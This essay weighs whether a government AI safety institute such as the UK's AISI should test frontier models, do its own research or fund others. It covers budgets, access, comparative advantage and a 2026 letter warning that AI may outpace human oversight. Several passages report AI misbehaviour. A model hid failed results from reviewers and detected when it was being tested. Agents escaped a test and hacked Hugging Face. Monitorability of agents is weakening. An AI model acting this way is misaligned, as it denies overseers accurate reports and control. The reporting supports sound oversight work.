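# What research a government AI safety institute is best placed to do

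## What a government AI safety institute is, and what it means to be well placed

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the most capable AI systems, tests them for dangerous abilities and advises ministers on the results. The UK and the US each announced one in November 2023, and several other governments followed within a year. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It studies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, here called developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers also do safety research, as do universities and nonprofits, so an institute with limited staff has to choose what to do itself and what to leave to them.

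### Where AISI came from and how big it is

AISI grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI that the British government launched in 2023 with £100 million. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2023), Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, explained the decision to go further: nobody can write sensible laws for a technology that nobody yet fully understands, so the government would build that understanding first. A few days later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's first parent department, published the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its more specific complaint was that most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, to no common standard, and that nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results.

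DSIT's stated mission for the institute was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It gave the institute three functions: testing advanced models, driving foundational safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The paper does not rank these functions.

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported funding of £66 million a financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to the UK's public supercomputers, part of a programme worth over £1.5 billion. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, a little under two years' funding at the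 earlier rate.

These are large sums for a body of this kind, but the institute spreads them widely. Its website gives seven examples of its research areas, including cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment and the resilience of society. An even split of 100 people would put about 14 on each, though the real teams are surely uneven. The choice of work matters because a new project of any size probably takes people away from an old one.

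AISI's place in government changed in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's government broke up DSIT and shared out its functions. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and coordinates the others. Computer Weekly reported that a minister, Ruth Anderson, was more specific in the House of Lords, telling peers that AISI would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new unit that also houses 10 Downing Street. By October the Cabinet Office and AISI were issuing joint announcements, although AISI's home page still had DSIT's name on it.

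### What AISI cannot do

AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, and it cannot block a release. DSIT wrote in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that companies would share information with it voluntarily. DSIT also ruled out having the institute certify any system as safe.

AISI instead has agreements with the major developers that give it access to their models, in some cases before the public can use them (pre-release access). In June 2026, a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, and that the early access served to identify risks in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers' willingness to cooperate seems to depend partly on the institute's competence. CFG's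 2024 survey, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, reports that some developers said they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, rather than because it was there first. CFG calls this evidence anecdotal.

An arrangement of this kind can fail for reasons unrelated to the developer or the institute. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from access to the newest models, and that AISI resumed its tests, including those of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, only in the autumn. The Cabinet Office's more diplomatic account, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), mentions only that evaluations were under way "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". On either account, a foreign government had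 a say in what AISI could test.

Parliament may change this. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present moment to 1833, when Britain created its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI has experts, but unlike those inspectors it has no law to enforce. The changes that ministers outlined that month mainly concern reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, not access to models. On 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and a developer could decline both.

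Pre-release tests need a developer's consent every time. A trial of how people use a chatbot already on the market depends much less on that consent, and theoretical work on alignment may not need it at all. If an institute did only pre-release testing, all its work would be of the kind that others can most easily stop.

### Institutes in other countries

The fullest comparisons of national institutes date from autumn 2024, and the details have changed since. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

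The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency, and had about a dozen staff and $10 million for 2024/25. It tested models, developed standards and did some research on subjects such as deepfake detection. The US government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Japan's institute, under the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, focused mostly on how to design and carry out tests and what standards might follow from them. Canada had set aside C$50 million over five years but had published little about its plans. The only activity Araujo and colleagues could list for it was testing, based on a partnership agreement with the UK.

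None of the three mainly funded other people's research at that date, and none had research ambitions on AISI's scale. The European Union's AI Office tests models too, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act, and CFG described it as the only body in the network with regulatory powers. CFG suggested that this double role might make it harder for the office to win the trust of AI companies, which is one argument for leaving an institute without regulatory powers.

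### Testing and safety research

Much of the disagreement about AISI concerns testing and safety research, which are easy to confuse. Testing, or evaluation, measures what a particular model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safety research aims to produce knowledge or methods that remain useful beyond any one model.

A clear example of testing is the AI Security Institute's 2026 comparison of hacking ability in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government planning its cyber defences wants to know this, but the figure applies to particular models and becomes outdated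 as new ones appear.

AISI's persuasion experiments, published in *Science*, are closer to pure research. AISI tested which factors make conversational AI more or less persuasive. If the findings are right, we should be able to learn something from them about models that nobody has built yet.

Some work is both testing and research. In 2023 DSIT proposed that the institute study the gap between what a model can do and what its testers observe. Testers narrow that gap by elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools or further training. Developing an elicitation method involves testing, because the developer has to try it on real models and record their scores. It is also research to the extent that the method can improve the tests of later models. Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, also falls into both categories. A rule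 that an institute should test and do no research would therefore need to specify how to treat such work.

### Comparative advantage

A good rule from economics is to give each task to whoever gives up the least other valuable work by doing it, even if someone else would do it better. The organization that gives up the least has a comparative advantage in that task.

Suppose that in one year a team at an AI company can produce either 6 results in alignment research (research on making AI systems reliably act as their makers and users intend) or 3 reports that test and compare several developers' models. In the same time, a team at a government institute can produce either 2 alignment results or 2 reports. The company team is better at both, but it gives up 2 alignment results for each report it produces, while the institute team gives up only 1.

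Now suppose the world needs 2 comparative reports this year. There are two simple ways to get them:

| Who writes the 2 reports | Company's alignment results | Institute's alignment results | Total results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The institute | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Both arrangements produce the same number of reports, but the second yields 2 more alignment results. So the institute should do the testing, even though the company tests faster. The institute can write only 2 reports a year, so if the world needed a third, the company would have to write it and give up 2 alignment results.

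The example misleads in several ways, some of them important. It treats all alignment results as equally valuable, and all reports as equally valuable, but one deep result may be worth more than five routine ones. If the institute employed the only person able to produce the deep result, counting outputs would give the wrong answer about what the institute is best placed to do.

The arithmetic also assumes that a report is equally useful whoever writes it. A company that tests its rivals' models has an interest in finding them dangerous, so readers may not believe such a finding even if the work is flawless. The company may not be able to write the report at all. DSIT noted in 2023 that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI firms share with one another, so a firm is unlikely to give a rival its unreleased model. Both points strengthen the case for having the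 institute do the testing, and the arithmetic leaves both out. Independence from industry is a matter of degree, however, and Araujo and colleagues record the criticism that the institutes' close working relations with companies might affect their impartiality.

The two extra results appear only if the company spends the time it saves on alignment. Nobody can make it do so, and it might prefer to work on its next product. Other teams could also write the reports. If a university group or a nonprofit would give up even less than the institute by writing them, as might be the case, the institute should do something else or pay that group to write them.

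Under the founding paper's simpler rule, the institute should focus on research that others in academia or industry cannot do or are not doing. This is a reasonable first filter, but work may be neglected because it is not worth much, and the rule does not account for what an institute would have to drop to fill a gap.

### Three views and four claimed strengths

There are three broad views of what a government AI safety institute should do. The first is that it should do its own safety research wherever the state has an edge over companies and academics. The second is that it should concentrate on testing and leave most research to organizations with more researchers and more computing power. The third is that it can contribute most by funding other researchers and bringing them together.

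Which of these is right depends largely on four strengths that people claim for the state. These are claims about what a government does well, so each still needs checking against what the institute would give up. The first is that the state can run large trials with human participants, such as trials of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous tasks. The second is that it can use classified expertise. DSIT went further in 2023, writing that only governments can test for national security risks because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The third is that it can compare different companies' models without having one of its own to sell. The fourth is that it can keep up long-term work that commercial pressure would push aside elsewhere.

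## The case for doing research where the state has an edge

The view that an institute should do its own research wherever the state has an edge starts from the economic argument that firms do less basic research than would be good for society. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the American economist Richard Nelson pointed out that a firm pays the whole cost of a basic discovery but collects only part of the benefit, because other people can use the discovery too. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), explained why charging for the knowledge is a poor solution. Knowledge does not run out when more people use it, so a price keeps some people from using it even though their use would cost nothing. But if a firm gives its discoveries away, it has little reason to do the research.

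### Which safety research firms neglect

Suppose a better method for detecting when a model hides its abilities would cost £10 million to develop and would save each of five developers £3 million. The method would be worth £15 million to the industry, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose £7 million while saving each of its rivals £3 million. The public might also gain, because fewer dangerous models would reach the market, but that gain would not show up in any company's accounts.

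Now suppose that the same £10 million would make one developer's chatbot give dangerous advice less often, and that this would bring in £12 million of business. The developer will pay for that without help. Much safety research is like this, since customers want models that do what they ask, and a company whose model causes a disaster risks losing them. Geoffrey Irving, who led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist, wrote in his 2024 essay *Why I joined AISI* that safety work inside the companies also speeds up AI progress in general. If so, developers have a commercial reason to do some of it.

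The economists' argument therefore applies best to research that mostly benefits people outside the company. Some of the projects that DSIT suggested for the institute in 2023 are of this kind, such as methods for checking whether an AI system complies with regulations, or ways of measuring AI's diffuse effects on society. A developer would not gain many subscriptions from regulators having a better way to inspect it. It might even prefer that some research not be done, because a finding that its product is dangerous could reduce its sales.

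Two things weaken this argument. Nelson expected large firms with many products to do more basic research than others, because they can find a use for unexpected results. The leading AI developers are few and large, so each probably captures a bigger share of the benefit than a small firm in a crowded industry would. Governments also face the same problem as firms. British taxpayers pay for AISI, but anyone in the world can use what it publishes, which may be partly why no other national institute had research ambitions on its scale in 2024.

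More importantly, the argument is about who should pay for research and doesn't settle who should do it. Arrow concluded that society would get enough research only if the government, or some other body not run for profit, financed it. A university could take the money and do the work. To justify a laboratory inside the state, supporters of this view have to identify research that government staff would do better, or with less other work given up, than anyone else with the same money.

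### How AISI chooses its research

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and to risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens. The institute also looks for solutions that are "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". Only this last criterion concerns who should do the work, since a university could also choose topics by severity.

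The agenda does not define "best delivered", but it describes three routes by which the institute expects its research to have an effect, and these suggest what the phrase means:

- **State awareness.** AISI shares its findings with decision makers in the British and American governments and with national security partners, so that they can choose better policies.
- **International protocols.** AISI turns findings into best practices and standards, and tries to bring developers and other countries together around them.
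- **Independent technical partner to labs.** AISI tests developers' models, tells the developers about worrying abilities and weak safeguards, and suggests improvements.

A project on crime shows how these routes work. AISI and its partners in government wrote a set of requests for help with crimes, such as running an embezzlement scheme without getting caught. The researchers reworded the requests to produce a large dataset, put them to various models, and had a language model grade each answer as a refusal, insubstantial help or substantial help. AISI acknowledges the method's obvious limits. The requests were text only, each got a single reply, and the grades measure whether a model complies, not whether its help would make the crime succeed. To study that, AISI planned to compare people using AI with people using only internet search.

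Developers can use such results to train their models to refuse more often. AISI also planned to share them with other parts of government, so that police forces could decide where to put their resources. A nonprofit could write similar requests and send the results to the same developers, but it would probably find it harder to learn from the Home Office and the police which crimes worry them most, and harder still to get a police force to move officers in response. On this view, the state has an edge because its researchers are close to both the people who understand a threat and the people who can act on it.

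This edge is hard to reconcile with the economic argument. AISI says that it cannot publish all its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and its public agenda omits the details of its research on what it calls dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that people could also misuse. Nelson and Arrow wrote about knowledge that others can use freely, which does not include secret findings. The better justification for secret work is the one used for defence research, that it protects people who never see the results.

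### Irving's two essays

Irving has probably given the fullest account of the view from inside AISI, and he changed his mind about part of it. He agreed to join in December 2023 and started in April 2024. In his 2024 essay, he described his job as technical work motivated by policy. Its two goals were to inform governments about AI risks and ways to reduce them, and to help society coordinate better on decisions that reduce risk.

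He claimed that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing approach still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. He was hopeful about the approaches given enough time, but market forces constantly pushed companies to choose speed over caution, even though most people in them meant well. He therefore saw great value in bringing the risks and uncertainties into the open, where governments could act on them and help companies coordinate.

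Irving also thought that all of safety research was short of staff, but that technical work close to policy had a worse shortage, especially of senior researchers. He therefore expected one more experienced person to achieve more there than in a company's safety team. He said this held only at the margin, and that it would be bad if everyone in technical safety did this kind of work.

This is a good argument for moving some experts into government but a weaker one for doing much research there, and at the time Irving did not see it as a reason to do so. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in 2026 as he prepared to leave, he recalls thinking of the move as setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He had believed that most of the research he wanted to do fitted better inside a developer, which has deeper access to frontier models and works at a larger scale.

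He now calls this "a bad take". Some research does go most smoothly inside a company, and his examples are work that needs reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) at full scale and work that needs complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models. But he says he was wrong to assume that this research mattered most. Companies concentrate on what they have the best tools for, and their culture and some groupthink narrow their efforts further. They therefore try a fairly small range of strategies, and nobody knows whether any of these will work. More outside organisations could try other strategies.

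If each company team does the research in which it has a comparative advantage, total output rises, but all the teams may end up betting on the same strategy. When nobody knows which strategy will succeed, some less efficient research on a neglected one can be worth more than further results on a popular one.

Irving writes that AISI's work is sometimes good because AISI is part of the British government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. Only the first kind of work is a reason to choose a state body over a nonprofit. If a project's value comes from the researchers' independence, the government could get the same value by paying a nonprofit to do it.

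One way to tell them apart is to imagine moving AISI's staff and budget to a charity. A mathematical proof about alignment would be just as valid there, but the crime project would lose its easy contact with the Home Office. The test is less clear for the cases on which the three views disagree, including the large trials, classified expertise, comparisons across companies and long-term work. A charity might run a good trial, for instance, but it might not be able to get the money, participants and permissions it would need.

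Irving's plans are consistent with the distinction. He was leaving AISI for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and planned to start an alignment research nonprofit while continuing to advise the institute. He evidently thinks a nonprofit can do useful alignment research, although he also urges senior researchers to join AISI.

Someone who favours a state laboratory could reply that the two kinds of work help each other. Letting researchers do ambitious independent work may help AISI attract better ones, who can then advise ministers when needed. Irving recommends AISI to younger researchers because it combines a public mission with cutting-edge technical work. The argument is plausible, but it justifies independent research mainly as a way to recruit and keep staff, and so supports only as much of it as that requires.

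### The letter of 29 November 2026

If the state's edge is that its researchers are close to people who can act, their findings should sometimes reach those people quickly. The most striking example so far is the letter to Burnham from AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). Burnham received it on a Sunday. The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and his office published the whole letter that afternoon.

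*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript in which the passages appear. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They believed, also with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports their judgement that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

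Some of the letter's evidence came from AI companies, including two figures reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

In its own tests, AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that with newer models the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster. AISI had also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which, according to Faisal, hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85% of runs that it was being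 tested. When Astra reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it saw the model's written reasoning.

The letter's warning that monitoring was getting weaker also had a basis in AISI's research. Three days after the letter, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening.

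Burnham read the letter out, and the Prime Minister's Office announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. It also announced four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

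It is hard to say how much of it the letter caused. A government does not usually design a Cabinet committee overnight, and Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. He told the MPs that his intervention came from conversations with the companies and other leaders as well as from AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, replied that the principles echoed many of those in his committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published less than two weeks earlier.

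So the letter probably did not change Burnham's mind by itself, but it gave him a public statement of the danger from people who had tested the models and did not sell any. Neither company head could have given him that. A nonprofit could have written a similar letter, but a Prime Minister would be very unlikely to read it to Parliament the next day. AISI still has its own interests, since a government that takes such a warning seriously is likely to give the institute more to do.

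AISI's findings had already reached policy in April, when Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that once required rare expertise. The two ministers cited AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*. The April warning and the November letter are better evidence for having technical staff in government than for having them do safety research. The Mythos results and much of the evidence in the November letter came from testing, so someone who thinks AISI should concentrate on testing could cite both cases just as well.

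### Whether advice would be enough

A sceptic might go further and say that a government can get this kind of influence without doing any studies of its own, by employing a few good scientists to read other people's research and explain it to ministers. Irving's experience offers some support for this. He recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that, in his first few days at the institute, officials asked him to help get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. He could do this mainly because of what he had learned at OpenAI and DeepMind, not because of AISI's research.

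Influence also depends on who holds which post. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) described Jade Leung as both AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister. Someone in that position can get a finding to the Prime Minister whether it comes from AISI or from a university in another country.

The objection is right about much of AISI's influence, but not all of it. An adviser could have told Burnham what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported about their use of AI, but not how Astra behaved in AISI's tests, because that took access to the model and people who knew how to test it. A government that relies on published research also depends on what others choose to study and publish. Byrne complained at the same hearing that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its use of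 AI. AISI could face similar restrictions, as it has no legal right to the material either, but its staff may still see evidence that they cannot publish and advise ministers on it.

Advisers' knowledge also goes out of date. Irving could correct the Seoul wording because he had recently worked at the frontier, and someone who had spent five years only reading papers would probably have done it less well. This is a reason for a government to keep some active researchers on staff, but it doesn't show how many. A few dozen might be enough to keep the government's judgement up to date.

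## The case for testing rather than research

If a few dozen active researchers are enough to keep a government well advised, the AI Security Institute (AISI) still has to decide what the rest of its technical staff should do. One answer is that they should test models and leave research to others. This would change the kind of body AISI is, since it describes itself as a research organisation and lists pre-release testing as one part of its work. Hardly anyone argues that AISI should only test models, but several writers have argued for parts of this position, and together their arguments make a strong case. Technical staff are scarce, testers have to work to companies' release dates, universities and companies can do the research, and a finding about a company's product carries more weight when it comes from a public body.

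### Scarce staff and short deadlines

AISI can't easily hire enough people to avoid choosing between testing and research. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, according to The Star, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay long. With so few people available at that salary, an extra research team probably means one fewer testing team.

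Testing also has deadlines that most research lacks. A warning about an unreleased model loses much of its value on the day the model comes out, while a proof about alignment is worth about as much if it arrives a month later. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the American institute published its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI had released the full version. OpenAI may well have seen the results earlier, but its customers did not see them until the evaluation was published.

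Suppose a developer gives AISI two weeks with a new model, and the people best able to test it are in the middle of a year-long research project. Stopping to test the model would delay the project by only two weeks. If they carry on with the project instead, the model may reach the public with a dangerous ability that nobody outside the company has looked for, and the harm could be large and impossible to undo.

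This is a good reason to give testing priority, but it doesn't show that AISI should do no research, because a project that waits two weeks still gets done. But projects would have to wait often. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first three years, or about one a month. If each test took two weeks, staff who did both testing and research would spend nearly half of every year on testing. An institute that wants both kinds of work therefore probably needs separate teams, which again means dividing up a small staff.

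Organisations outside government can do much of the research, but they can test models too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has pre-release access at OpenAI and Anthropic and publishes its findings. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* proposes a network of such laboratories at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding. Anyone who wants the state to do the testing has to explain why METR, or several organisations like it, would not be enough.

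### Why the tester should be a public body

Sunak's explanation, in an interview for the article in The Star, was that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that the job belongs to democratic institutions. The first point would justify any outside tester, but the claim about democratic institutions needs more support, and there are at least two arguments for it.

METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with, as Tech Policy Press notes, and groups without such relationships often cannot get full access to models. METR's results may still be right, but readers have to trust that the relationship did not affect them. AISI also depends on companies for access, but not for its budget.

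The other argument is about who acts on the test results. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November 2026 that the government, answering to Parliament, must decide how much risk the public should accept. A minister who wants to restrict a product, or make hospitals spend money preparing for it, will find it easier to rely on evidence from people who answer to the same Parliament. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) similarly describes the institutes as a bridge between scientific assessment and policy.

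Since 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested facial recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, and has ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and races. Brookings presents this as a template for testing frontier AI, because buyers use the rankings to choose between products. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a facial match is either right or wrong, whereas there is no agreed point at which an AI model becomes too dangerous. AISI also does not certify models as safe.

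Even people who want compulsory tests disagree about whether the government must run them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* names two strong options for the US: sending models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or creating private auditors called independent verification organisations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, would have the government test models and inspect developers from the start. In its proposal, accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government would impose binding consequences. This suggests that being a public body matters most for deciding what happens to a model, and somewhat less for testing it, which is the only one of the two that AISI does.

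### What the main supporters want

Dean Ball, who writes about American AI policy, comes fairly close to the testing view in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. He wrote it in early 2025, after a White House memo suggested that federal agencies consider firing probationary staff, a group that included nearly everyone at the American institute. Ball wanted the federal government to be able to evaluate whether determined attackers could use frontier models to cause catastrophic harm. The institute was already doing this, so he thought the government should keep it and increase its funding. He also liked that it had no regulatory powers.

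In the longer term, Ball wanted the institute to do more. He imagined a hospital executive considering buying an AI system to update health records. The state regulator's guidance amounts to telling the hospital to do a good job, and nobody has defined what that means. Ball's answer was better measurement. He thought the institute should release free tools for building evaluations, publish guidelines and perhaps pay for tests of the tasks that matter in particular industries. Inventing ways to measure AI is partly research, and Ball's ideal institute would do quite a lot of it.

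The US government has since partly met his more urgent request. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified government assessment of AI models' cyber abilities. That may help the government prepare, but it is not much use to the hospital.

The Brookings commentary, which gives its author's view and not Brookings's, is about the same American institute and has a narrower aim. The author wanted Congress to establish the agency permanently and dedicate it to evaluating what the latest models can do and assessing how well developers have reduced specific risks to national security and public safety. Developers would take part voluntarily. The author dismissed the idea of out-of-control AI destroying humanity as a speculative distraction, so this agency would presumably do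 little of the work on human control that AISI described to Burnham in November 2026. But the author also wanted the institute's scientific work to continue, including developing objective measures of trustworthiness.

The commentary urged Congress to put the institute on a legal footing by passing a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had promised to reintroduce. Obernolte has since proposed the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The act builds on the idea of independent verification organisations, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by one of the people who developed that idea. Obernolte, whom the commentary relied on to protect public testing, now also sees a large role for private testers.

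In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, wanted AISI to do a different kind of testing. Its *Safety first?* (2024) came out six months after AISI's launch and drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations. *Safety first?* doubted that the methods were mature enough to rely on alone. It also pointed out that a test covers one version of a model, and that a developer can change the product afterwards. Even a small change may undo its safety features. It further argued that safety depends on where people use a system, so a laboratory test of GPT-4 reveals little about a particular app built on it.

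They therefore wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular sectors on testing products in use, including tools the government was trying out. They wanted new laws to give AISI access to models and training data, and to let it and other regulators block unsafe releases. They also saw a pressing need for independent research in the public interest, to balance the research that companies design for themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's position therefore gives little support to the view that AISI should test and do no research. The institute has continued to warn against relying too much on evaluations. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes Andrew Strait, an associate director: "Governing AI is about more than just evaluating AI."

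All three wanted a public body that evaluates AI, and none objected to research. They disagreed mainly about whether that body should have the power to require tests. Ball and the Brookings author were content for tests to be voluntary, while the Ada Lovelace Institute thought voluntary tests were close to pointless.

### The Mythos test

AISI's work on Mythos, the model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best example of what testing can achieve. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Most outsiders had no way to check Anthropic's claim about its own product, and a sceptic could reasonably have suspected that it was advertising.

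AISI could check because it had access to Mythos for safety testing, which no other government body outside the US had. It published its findings six days after the announcement. Security experts cited them widely, according to The Star, and British ministers based their warning to business leaders that month on them.

The tests that mattered here measured cyber ability. In the same period, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI, presumably including Mythos, could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. Long tasks are revealing because each step adds another chance to fail. A model that had a 95% chance of completing each step and could not retry would finish all 32 about 19% of the time, but at 99% per step it would finish about 72% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore turn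 a model that helps with parts of an attack into one that usually completes it, and a test of single steps could easily miss the change.

Companies and ministers needed to know that week whether to believe Anthropic, and a long research project could not have answered that in time. A university group with the same skills would probably not have had the model. But a realistic 32-step attack takes more than six days to design, so AISI must have had much of its testing equipment ready beforehand. The Mythos episode is stronger evidence for having testers who are prepared and free to start at once than for having them do nothing else between models.

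### Whether tests matter without power to act

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that testing is meaningful only when the law also gives somebody the power to withhold approval. It compared AISI with drug regulators, which can stop a company from selling a drug until it meets their standards. If AISI found a serious danger in a model, the developer could still release it.

In 2024 there was good evidence that the voluntary system was failing even earlier, when AISI asked for access to models. Three of the four main developers had reportedly not given it the pre-release access it requested. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs had called on the next government to identify any developers that had refused. But access improved without any new law. By 2026 AISI was testing Mythos before almost anyone else, although the American government's intervention later that year showed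 that access was still fragile. The improvement was also partial, because AISI's researchers still receive no information about how companies train their leading models.

Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that findings change what people do even when nobody has to act on them. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its red team, the staff who simulate attacks on AI systems, took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and then report back to AISI. Public information about a model's weaknesses also gives its developer a financial reason to fix them, Brookings argues, because businesses avoid products they can't trust.

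This reply is convincing for problems that developers lose little by fixing, such as a trick that gets past their safeguards. Blocking the trick also spares them some embarrassment. A developer would lose more by delaying a profitable model for three months, and the Mythos case doesn't show that AISI could bring about such a delay, because Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model when AISI published its results. The findings most clearly affected the behaviour of ministers, and perhaps of the businesses that ministers warned.

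Tests can influence customers only if the results are published. AISI keeps much of its research private for good security reasons, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies, but a company risks less by ignoring a private warning than a public one. Tests without legal power still have some value, but they are weakest where a developer has the most money at stake.

### The Commons committee and a separate regulator

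By autumn 2026 several parliamentary committees were asking whether voluntary cooperation was still enough. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether it was considering new legal requirements in response. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne, saying only that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. After a hearing on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, current company representatives, AISI and officials, Byrne complained that the government had still not decided how or when to act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new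 inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

The inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed on 18 November. In it, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, two of which directly concern testing. The first is that nobody has the legal power to obtain a model. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

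The other problem is the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. Even with full use of a model, AISI could be unable to check what its developer says about it. If a company claims that it closely monitors the AI agents it uses internally, an outsider can't confirm that by questioning the model. Somebody would have to see the company's records and talk to its staff. Burnham seemed to have something like this in mind when, according to the transcript Byrne published, he told MPs that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs".

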